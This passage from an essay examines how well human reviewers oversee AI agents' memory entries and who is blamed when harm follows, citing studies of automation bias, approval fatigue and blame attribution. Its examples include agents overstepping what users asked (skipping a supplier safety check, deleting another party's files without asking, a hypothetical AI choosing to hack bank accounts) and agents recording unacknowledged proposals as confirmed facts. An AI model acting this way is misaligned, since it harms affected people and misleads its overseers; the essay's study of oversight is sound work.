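Those admission rates come from mid-sized open models and shouldn't be read as human error rates. A person may be quicker to notice an unsupported causal claim, at least early in the day. The findings about the entries themselves are more likely to apply to human reviewers, because an entry that combines facts from different sessions presents the same problem to any reader.

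Wording can also hide who decided something. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of how Hermes Agent and a second personal agent, OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the agent had made and the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals that reached the store, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information. Zhan and colleagues saw claims gain authority in a similar way during consolidation, but here it had happened by the time the agent wrote its memory, so the error would already be in the entry when a reviewer first saw it. A reviewer who is also the user may remember that she never agreed, but a reviewer in another department has no recollection of the exchange to check the entry against.

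### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People check less than they could when a machine has already proposed an answer, a tendency called automation bias. A medical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

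Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and from the general public made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. They switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but committing to an answer first may help. A memory reviewer normally starts with the agent's wording instead, and has to think of an alternative on her own.

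*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study that used short written medical cases, is the experiment closest in form to memory review. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less on average than the correct ones. The percentages themselves don't transfer from these medical and identification tasks to memory review, because the tasks all had a right answer at the time of the decision, which a memory entry may not have.

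Permission prompts are closer to memory review in one respect, because the same person approves the same agent's requests all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

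Anthropic ran a more informative, controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making that check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better. Neither caveat explains the decline within a session as easily.

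The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they do read some requests. A memory entry resembles a plan because it is ordinary prose about how the agent should work, but if dozens arrive each day and interrupt the reviewer's other work, they are more like permission prompts. I expect the number of entries to determine whether reviewers treat them like plans or like permission prompts, but nobody has tested this.

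People without a software background also seem to miss bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and other chores. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, even though they had only 18 decisions to make and bad actions were far more common than they would be in routine work.

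Choosing a conscientious reviewer may not ensure that the entries that matter get caught. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none.

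Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than trust. This is a problem for memorywire's learning option, which counts ten approvals the same way whether the reviewer was tired or careful.

### The arithmetic of a year's approvals

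The inputs below are assumptions, and the catch rate is generous. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 entries in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each, without breaks. Over 250 working days she decides on 75,000 entries. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, she sees 75 harmful entries a year. If she catches 80%, she stops 60, and the other 15 enter the store with her approval.

She will also reject some harmless entries by mistake. If she rejects 2% of them, that comes to about 1,500 a year, and only about 4% of her rejections are of harmful entries. Her colleagues lose six useful notes a day and see her stop something harmful about once every four days, if they can tell it was harmful. They could understandably ask her to be less strict. She could wrongly reject no more than about 1 in 1,250 harmless entries if half of her rejections were to be right at the same catch rate.

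The next table varies the workload and the catch rate but keeps the assumed share of harmful entries at 1 in 1,000. The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment.

| Entries per day | Time for each | Harmful entries per year | Approved if she catches 80% | Approved if she catches 50% | Approved if she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 300 | 96 seconds | 75 | 15 | 37.5 | 65 |
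| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 250 | 50 | 125 | 216 |

The top row looks much better partly because it covers only one reviewer's share of the entries. If a deployer divides 300 daily entries among five reviewers, its agents still propose 75 harmful entries a year. At an 80% catch rate, 15 get through, three under each reviewer's name. Splitting the work reduces that total only if the extra time helps each reviewer catch more.

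The 80% figure may be too high when harmful entries are so rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people in its labelling experiments missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Harmful entries at 1 in 1,000 would be a hundred times rarer than those targets.

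The true rate of harmful entries could be higher or lower than 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, nearly 30% of the reviewer's rejections would be justified, but she would miss 150 harmful entries a year. And if about a fifth of entries are unsupported, as in Liu and Zhao's data, then 60 of the 300 she reviews each day have a flaw. Nearly all of those 60 are harmless, so finding a flaw would do little to help her identify the harmful ones.

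Even an excellent reviewer will, over time, approve entries that look bad later. At the original workload, a reviewer who caught 99% of harmful entries would have a 53% chance of approving at least one in a year, if her misses were independent.

### "Nothing is urgent, and the entries are short"

A defender of approval gates could reply that memory review is far easier than the jobs Elish studied. The crew of Flight 447 had a little over four minutes to react, and the driver in Tempe had seconds. A memory reviewer can wait until the next day to read an entry, which is only a sentence or two long.

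This is partly right. The GovMem reviewers could go back to the evidence and argue over hard cases, which a pilot in a stall can't do. A reviewer with eight minutes could at least open the session that an entry came from. But at 300 entries a day, reviewers have to rush even though the task isn't inherently urgent.

Attention can also fade in work without emergencies. Munirathinam compares memorywire's approval step to code review, where a decision can take hours or days. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, and grouped the reviews by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5,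 probably because of longer queues rather than longer reading.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may simply have improved, which would justify some of the extra approval. But the reviewers who became more approving were also the ones whose comments fell most. They weren't just becoming more lenient about everything, because approval of human-written code in the same projects went down over the period. The explanation may not matter much for a memory reviewer, because if she relaxes as an agent's entries get better, she will also read the rare harmful entry less attentively.

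Researchers disagree about how much time pressure contributes to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, calls the evidence mixed and notes that the bias also appears when people have just one task. It suggests that the difficulty of checking the output may be a cause. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to confirm independently. If that is right, the length of an entry matters less than the work needed to check it.

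Short text can take a lot of checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and their files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A note such as "favour speed" is similar, because its effect depends on orders that nobody has placed yet. Trained annotators also had trouble with memory entries when building the test of agents' long-term memory described in *DyadMem* (2026). Whether to keep an entry often depended on the surrounding conversation, and the written rules did not cover such cases. Annotators and researchers decided on ambiguous entries together, using the original dialogue.

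Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. More time mainly helps the overseer identify errors, and it can't help if the entry contains none. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, the memories that biased the agents included a fondness for skimming novels, which was true, so any reviewer would have approved it. To see the danger, the reviewer would have needed to know that the agent would later merge a product catalogue. Reviewers also can't see how consolidation will later rewrite the entries they approve. They get little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the harm appears months later and may never be connected to the entry.

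With a whole afternoon, the wholesaler's reviewer could have pulled the March delivery records, read the complaints and called a few customers. Everything she found would have confirmed the note, and she would probably have approved it with more confidence.

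## Whom do people blame when a human was involved?

The bottling company that lost production when the seals failed could blame the agent that skipped the safety check, the wholesaler that let a consolidation process run without review, or the employee who approved "favour speed" in March. Elish's accidents suggest that the employee would get the blame. Researchers have since tested similar questions by asking people to read about a harm and say who was at fault. The results support Elish less consistently than the accidents do, and in some experiments people blame the machine more than the human.

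Participants in these experiments judge users, drivers, doctors and bank staff, none of whom approve memory entries, so each experiment only partly resembles the reviewer's position. The experiments measure where blame goes, not whether the person deserves it.

### When the AI chose the harmful means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments based on one story. A user named Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants in the UK and US rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 and Brown 45.

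The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself. They also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. These are the average blame ratings:

| Story | Blame on whoever gave the instruction | Blame on whoever did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 (human) | 47 (AI) |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 (human) | 74 (AI) |
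| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 (AI) | 87 (human) |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 26 (AI) | 94 (human) |

A human always got more blame than an AI in the same role. Different participants read the stories with the roles swapped, so a little of this may come from the sample, but gaps of 20 to 40 points are hard to explain that way. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction.

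The wholesaler's reviewer is closest to the second row, because she endorsed a general aim and the agent later chose a harmful way to pursue it. Going by these numbers, most people would blame the agent more than her, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. If she had approved the July wording, "Speed outranks supplier checks", she would be closer to the first row, where the human takes most of the blame. Her share of the blame therefore depends largely on the exact wording she approved, and on whether people notice that the agent acted on different wording.

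She would probably still get some blame. In another version of the story, Brown only tells the AI that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI sets itself the goal of getting money. He still got 49 for blame, almost the same as when he asked the AI to get money.

Adding other people to the story can reduce the blame placed on the user. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, Brown's blame ratings fell and the AI's hardly changed, even though the new version also mentioned that Brown had left the AI unsupervised. His average blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, although his own actions were the same. A reviewer might therefore receive less blame if an incident report describes the model, the memory store and the consolidation process separately,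 instead of mentioning only "the AI" and the employee who approved its note.

### When the AI cannot bear fault

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, so any fault people assign to it must be reassigned to someone else or dropped. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that fault goes. They recruited 199 US adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified legal test under which a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened with such care, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then acted as a juror in two of four invented civil cases, which produced 398 records.

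Every case had a victim, a user who had given an AI system a task, and a company that had both developed and deployed the system. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
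3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into payment and divided it once more, which seldom made much difference.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI in 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the data-loss records, the two cases where the company's system had clearly contributed to the harm, but in only 16% of the records for the kidnapping call and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

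That left 97 usable records in which the AI's share had to go somewhere in the second phase. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the victim or the user takes on fault that the company could have absorbed, and they measure it in two ways. One participant's verdicts on the leaked manuscript show the difference:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
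| Second verdict if the company absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second verdict if all three shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Actual second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure compares the actual verdict with the second row. The victim gained 15 points and the user 10, so 25 points leaked. The proportional measure compares the verdict with the third row, which divides each of the three original shares by 0.85 so they total 100 again. On that measure the victim gained about 13 points and the user about 4, for a total of 17. The company benefited on both measures, ending with less fault than it had when the AI also had a share.

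Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records on the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 on the proportional one, which excludes two people who had given the AI all the fault and so left nothing to rescale. The higher figure includes anyone who simply scaled up the remaining shares, as another participant with the same first verdict did, ending at 12%, 47% and 41%. The 26 records are therefore better evidence that some people actively push the AI's fault towards individuals.

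The user's share of fault is more relevant to a memory reviewer than the victim's. The user gained fault in 48 of the 97 records on the absolute measure and 16 of the 95 on the proportional one. The effect is real, but in most cases people assigned the user no more fault than rescaling would give. One juror instead reasoned that if a machine can't be accountable, its creator should carry the burden.

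### The deleted files

The data-loss case is the closest of the four to ordinary agent work. The owner of an electronics store shares a web server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The store owner manages the server but doesn't label the files and ignores two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds his neighbour's data. The system finds that the disk is full. Because food-delivery complaints must be settled within two days, it assumes that order records older than a week are useless and deletes them without asking. Most belong to the electronics store, which loses $100,000.

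The wholesaler's agent made a similar mistake. In both cases, a rule that made sense in one setting did damage in another, and the person who gave the task never saw the rule. One juror put 65% of the fault on the AI because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". An approval gate would add that check, but it would also add a person who had given approval. The case includes no such person, so we can't tell from it how much fault jurors would assign to her.

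Nguyen and colleagues also asked the jurors whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. They then compared pairs of parties who had both contributed unintentionally. When one party had a greater obligation and ability to prevent the harm, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with the 58% expected if fault had been assigned at random.

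A memory reviewer looks blameworthy on this test because her job was to stop harmful entries and she had a button for rejecting them. An outsider could easily assume that she had a duty to prevent the loss and was able to, without asking what she could have known in March.

### Shared mistakes, from cars to loan teams

Researchers studied shared control in cars well before AI agents were common. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described fatal crashes in cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a human or a machine. The journal version appeared as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2019).

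When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, with no significant difference between humans and machines. When both made mistakes, with the main driver heading for a pedestrian and the backup driver failing to step in, people blamed the machine less than the human. For the same mistake, a machine main driver got an average blame rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the gap.

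Like the reviewer, the backup driver is supposed to notice the other party's error and stop it. But the comparison depends on whether people see the reviewer's approval as an error. If they think only the agent went wrong, by skipping the check in August, this is a single-error case and they will probably put most of the blame on the agent. If they think the March note was a mistake the reviewer should have caught, they may blame the agent less because she was involved.

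Later driving studies disagree about how far people favour machines. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. But they compared a machine driver with a human driver, while the earlier experiments found leniency towards machines when the two shared control and both failed. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, report that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid, which is worrying for a reviewer whose entry contained no visible error. Zhai and colleagues, however, found that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. Some responsibility remains even at high levels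 of automation, according to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff that reviews this work.

More recent experiments have studied office work instead of driving. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told about 1,800 people that a two-member bank team had mishandled loan applications. Nothing in the story showed which member had made the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

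In the fourth experiment, participants put 64 out of 100 points of blame on an employee whose teammate was an AI and 55 on one whose teammate was another person. The difference also appeared when people imagined themselves as the employee, with 56 points against 45. Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague, and in the second experiment this accounted for part of the difference. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but they found the effect in all four experiments.

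This seems to contradict the bank-hacking result, where the AI got most of the blame. But Henry Brown's AI plainly chose to commit a crime, while nobody could tell who had gone wrong in the loan team. The slider also made participants take a point from one party to give it to the other. People plausibly blame an AI when they can see it choosing the harm, and blame the human by default when they can't. The wholesaler's investigation starts out like the loan team's, because the July rule has no reviewer's name on it and no clear origin.

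### Approving or rejecting the AI's advice

Unlike the experiments described so far, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examined a human's decision to accept or reject an AI's proposal. Its 2,808 participants were members of the public in the US and Germany, and German physicians. They read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. A hospital AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

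When the AI recommended the standard dose, the US public gave doctors who accepted it an average rating of 5.45 out of 7 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to matter. Both German groups also rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, and rated them about the same for accepting or rejecting unusual advice.

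This is the most favourable result for memory reviewers in any of these experiments. Approving an AI's proposal did not count against the doctor, even though the patient had been harmed, and approving conventional advice counted in the doctor's favour. "Favour speed" sounds conventional, so people might well conclude that any careful employee would have approved it.

This result is only partly reassuring for reviewers, for two reasons. First, participants rated how reasonable a decision was, not who was to blame, and someone can think the reviewer acted reasonably but still blame her first. Second, the experiment gave rejected and accepted advice the same bad outcome. Rejecting a memory entry rarely leads to harm that people can trace, so in practice a reviewer will mostly have to defend her approvals.

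### How overseers judge themselves

Reviewers may feel more or less responsible than other people think they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each, a problem such as bad weather came up, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A decision aid left six, four, two or one of the actions open and greyed out any others. In the last video, every action ended in a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

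People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it, but their view of the developer's responsibility did not change.

Participants who were offered only one action could refuse it, but they did so in only about 3% of their decisions, and the other groups rejected every option even less often. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, since refusing could not solve the drone's problem. A memory reviewer is somewhat better off, because rejecting an entry keeps it out of the store. But a reviewer with a long queue and a command that approves everything in it may feel much as the participants with one option did.

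The drone experiment measures how overseers judge themselves, not how outsiders judge them, and these judgments can differ. In the loan experiments, participants assigned 64 points to somebody else who had worked with an AI and 56 to themselves in the same position. A reviewer who thinks of her approval as a formality could therefore find that a customer who reads the log blames her more than she expected.

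*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who answer for AI decisions at work. The doctors used AI as an assistant and kept the final say, but the bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made. One of them said of rejected applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another could not explain why one customer was approved and a friend in a very similar situation was denied. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, but the software gave them little way to take this into account.

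Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker remains accountable for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the AI. Formally, a memory reviewer is in the doctors' position, since she has the final say on each entry. In practice, she may be closer to a recruiting director in the third group, who said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". After a loss, her position is like the bank employee's but worse, because the log records her approval, while the bank employee can truthfully say that the software decided.

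Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and because each role came from a single industry, the effects of role and industry are hard to separate. Having to explain a decision is also milder than being blamed for it. The pattern has some outside support. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a field study in *Harvard Business Review* that found workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology defending AI decisions they had not made.

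### What to expect for a memory reviewer

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on blame for approving an agent's memory, so any forecast has to draw on results from other settings. The agent would probably take much of the initial blame if people learned that it chose to skip the supplier check. The reviewer would probably still get some, and more if the entry she approved reads like an order or if nobody can reconstruct how the July rule arose. Her share could grow again when the customer or a court needs someone who can bear fault. The mock jurors' responses suggest that this last shift would be far from universal, but they were judging users and companies, with no employer to take the blame for its staff.

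The amount of blame therefore depends heavily on how people hear about the incident. The deployer holds the logs and will often write the first account. If that account includes only the March note, the approval date and a name, it omits most of the information that led people in these experiments to blame someone other than the human.

An experiment could test this by describing the same failed order of seals to all participants and varying whether a person, an automatic check or nobody had approved the March note. Half of the participants would also see how consolidation rewrote the note in May and July. If they blamed the reviewer as much as the other half did, she would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense. If they blamed her much less, a complete account of the incident would protect her better than any change to the approval gate.

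## How much of the blame does the reviewer deserve?

People's blame can be misplaced, so the experiments cannot show how much blame the wholesaler's reviewer deserves for the bottling company's $400,000 loss. That depends on what she contributed to the loss and what she could have known.

### Contribution and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and understood it well enough. Faas and colleagues apply similar conditions to people who oversee AI. The overseer's actions must have contributed to the harm, and she must have understood the decision in front of her well enough.

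The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to break down the second condition. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems he must have known that he was starting the treadmill with her on it, that this was wrong or would hurt her, that an injury might follow, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

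Philosophers disagree about how precise John's foresight has to be. Some think he must have expected the kind of injury that occurred, while others think he only needed to expect that someone would get hurt. The wholesaler's reviewer did not foresee that the agent would skip a safety check on seals. But anyone who works in operations knows that hurrying causes mistakes, so on the looser view she had some warning. That warning was weak, because she had good reason to assume that the purchasing manual still applied.

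### From approval to the failed order

Suppose the wholesaler's operations director set up the agent, switched on the monthly consolidation and decided how many entries the reviewer handles. The two conditions then give different results at different points in the story.

| Moment | What the reviewer contributed | What she could have known | Who else had control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: she approves "favour speed" | She let the note into the store | The note was accurate, the advice was sensible, and haste has risks | The director, who set her workload and chose what she sees |
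| May and July: consolidation rewrites the note | Nothing further | Nothing, because nobody showed her the new text | The director, who let it run without review, and the developer, who built it |
| August: the agent skips the check | Nothing further | Nothing | The director, who let the agent place orders without enforcing the check |

What she did in March contributed to the loss, but rejecting the note might not have prevented it. The agent could have proposed something similar in April, because consolidation also reads the records of past sessions, which contained the same complaints about late deliveries.

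The long gap between the reviewer's decision and the harm is typical of agents with memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that an outdated preference can govern an action months later. By August the reviewer could not have stopped the order, because she did not know about it.

Faas and colleagues point out that the dominant philosophical accounts reserve moral responsibility for beings with capacities that computers lack. If those accounts are right, the agent deserves no blame for choosing to skip the check, even though many people would blame it. But it doesn't follow that the reviewer deserves more blame as a result.

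### Three reviewers

Suppose first that the reviewer carelessly approved a whole queue with one command and never read the note. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of what is wrong with her later conduct. The reviewer's ignorance is her own fault, so it doesn't excuse her.

The reviewer deserves criticism for not doing her job. But her carelessness probably made no difference to the seals, because a careful reader would have approved "favour speed" too. If the note had already said "Speed outranks supplier checks", reading it would have revealed the danger, and a reviewer who approved it unread would deserve a substantial share of the blame.

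Some philosophers would excuse her even then. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses a person unless it results from an earlier choice she knew was wrong. This wouldn't excuse a reviewer who decides one morning to stop reading, but it might excuse one whose attention fades over hundreds of entries, as the testers' attention seemed to in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

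But this argument would excuse many people who seem to be at fault. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the danger at the time. And if blame required conscious awareness, people could avoid it by not thinking about what they do. This objection is persuasive for someone whose job is to pay attention, although a workload that wears down her attention is at least a partial excuse.

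Now suppose that she was careful and checked the note against the delivery records before approving it. She contributed to the loss but deserves no blame for it, because she didn't know where her approval would lead and her ignorance wasn't her fault. A critic could fairly fault her for not adding "but never skip supplier checks" if the company had told reviewers to write limits into every entry. Without such an instruction, that is too much to expect, because general advice can conflict with any number of other rules and she had no reason to single out this one.

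In the last version, the reviewer gets several hundred entries a day, too many to read, and she can't reject any without the director's signature, which he rarely gives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person isn't in control merely because she is "in the loop". Their example is someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on, and this reviewer is in much the same position. If she did anything wrong, it was to keep quiet about approving entries unread, and how wrong that was depends on whether she could have complained without risking her job. The director caused her ignorance of what the entries said, so he deserves most of the blame for it.

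### Is she a moral crumple zone?

The careful reviewer and the overloaded one would both be moral crumple zones if the wholesaler blamed them for the loss. Elish's three conditions give some idea of how likely the wholesaler is to do that.

The best-fitting condition is that nothing malfunctioned. Consolidation merged entries, the software retrieved the result, and the agent followed the rule it found. Unlike the Therac-25 case, this one has no proven bug to blame, so an inquiry will look for a person. It will find the name of the person who approved the March note in the log.

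What the reviewer could know and do is harder to classify. Like the Therac-25 technicians, who could not tell from the machine that it was delivering overdoses, she could not tell from the note that it would lead to harm. But the log shows that she could have rejected the note and didn't, so there is an obvious moment to point to, as there was at Three Mile Island.

Elish also expects crumple zones to form right after a highly publicized accident. A failed order of seals may never make the news, though a hospital ward without dressings might. Even without publicity, a director who has to call an angry customer that afternoon needs an explanation as urgently as a reporter does.

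The delay between approval and harm makes the reviewer less likely to become a moral crumple zone, because after five months people may not think of her at all. But it doesn't protect her the way delay protected the technicians. Their delay came after the first overdose and let investigators start work before the press did. The reviewer's delay comes before the harm, and consolidation keeps rewriting the evidence during that time.

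When an entry has a visible fault, the reviewer's time to think is another reason not to call her a moral crumple zone. A reviewer who can take a day over a sentence has more control than a pilot in a stall. But an entry like "favour speed" has no visible fault, so extra time makes her look more responsible without helping her prevent harm.

The analogy with Elish's operators fails because they were dealing with machines already in trouble, while a memory reviewer acts before anything has gone wrong and helps decide what the agent will rely on. That makes her more like the managers and designers who, in Elish's view, escape blame too easily. If she is one of them, it may be fair to hold her accountable.

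### Answerable without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets an agent's terms in advance must answer for the results even if she did nothing wrong. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her professional correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, there would be little point in having the agent. But if she only checks overall patterns now and then, she will miss things that matter to her. Declining any one meeting might be reasonable, but over a week the agent could turn away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

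Baum and colleagues propose that she write what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then regularly read what the agent has done and revise the agenda.

A person in this position has what they call strict moral answerability, a duty to explain and respond for an outcome regardless of fault. A student who lost supervision can demand an explanation, and the group leader has to give one. She can justify herself by showing that the agenda was adequate and the agent did nothing wrong. Or she can admit that the agenda had a gap and offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

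The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of duty. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and that she had none if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity, and that a person with no chance to prevent a harm when it happens may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The group leader has that earlier chance every time she revises the agenda.

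This is partly right. The bottling company deserves an explanation even if everyone at the wholesaler behaved reasonably, and "nobody could have known" is a poor one. Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide. In their view, the person who sets the terms and the company that supplies the system can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The mock jurors could not express that view because they had to divide 100% of the fault among several parties.

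### Who sets the agent's terms?

Baum and colleagues build on two conditions for meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first proposed for autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. In Baum and colleagues' version, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take responsibility for it.

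The wholesaler's agent fails to track the reviewer's reasons. She approved "favour speed" because late deliveries were causing complaints. If deliveries had become punctual in June and the complaints had stopped, her reason would no longer have applied, but the agent would have kept favouring speed because consolidation had removed the reason from the note in May. Baum and colleagues repeat another philosopher's example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The wholesaler's agent has the same fault, since it followed the wording of the note without the purpose behind it.

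She doesn't meet the tracing condition either, because she didn't understand consolidation and couldn't change it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss an invented reviewer in a similar position, who checks about 300 proposals a day from a loan company's agent. The agent guesses which borrowers are women and proposes freezing their accounts or sending them to collection more often than for other borrowers at the same level of risk. The pattern shows up only when someone compares many proposals. Darapaneni and colleagues call this reviewer a moral crumple zone and conclude that her approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly, and that the company remains accountable for the frozen accounts.

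The operations director fits Baum and colleagues' description much better. He decides what the agent is for, which checks it may never skip, whether anyone reads the consolidated text and how much time reviewers get. He may fail the tracing condition as well, if he switched consolidation on without knowing what it does. In that case perhaps nobody at the wholesaler has meaningful control, and naming him as the person responsible won't change that. But he could have found out before he put the agent to work, and Baum and colleagues argue that people should hold off using a system they can't properly oversee.

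The developer would have to answer too. Baum and colleagues want software to preserve a person's instructions as reasons that can give way to other reasons, and to apply her later corrections reliably. "Late deliveries cause complaints, so favour speed" can give way to a safety concern, but "Speed outranks supplier checks" can't, and it stays in the store after someone deletes the March note. They hold the provider accountable for failures of this kind.

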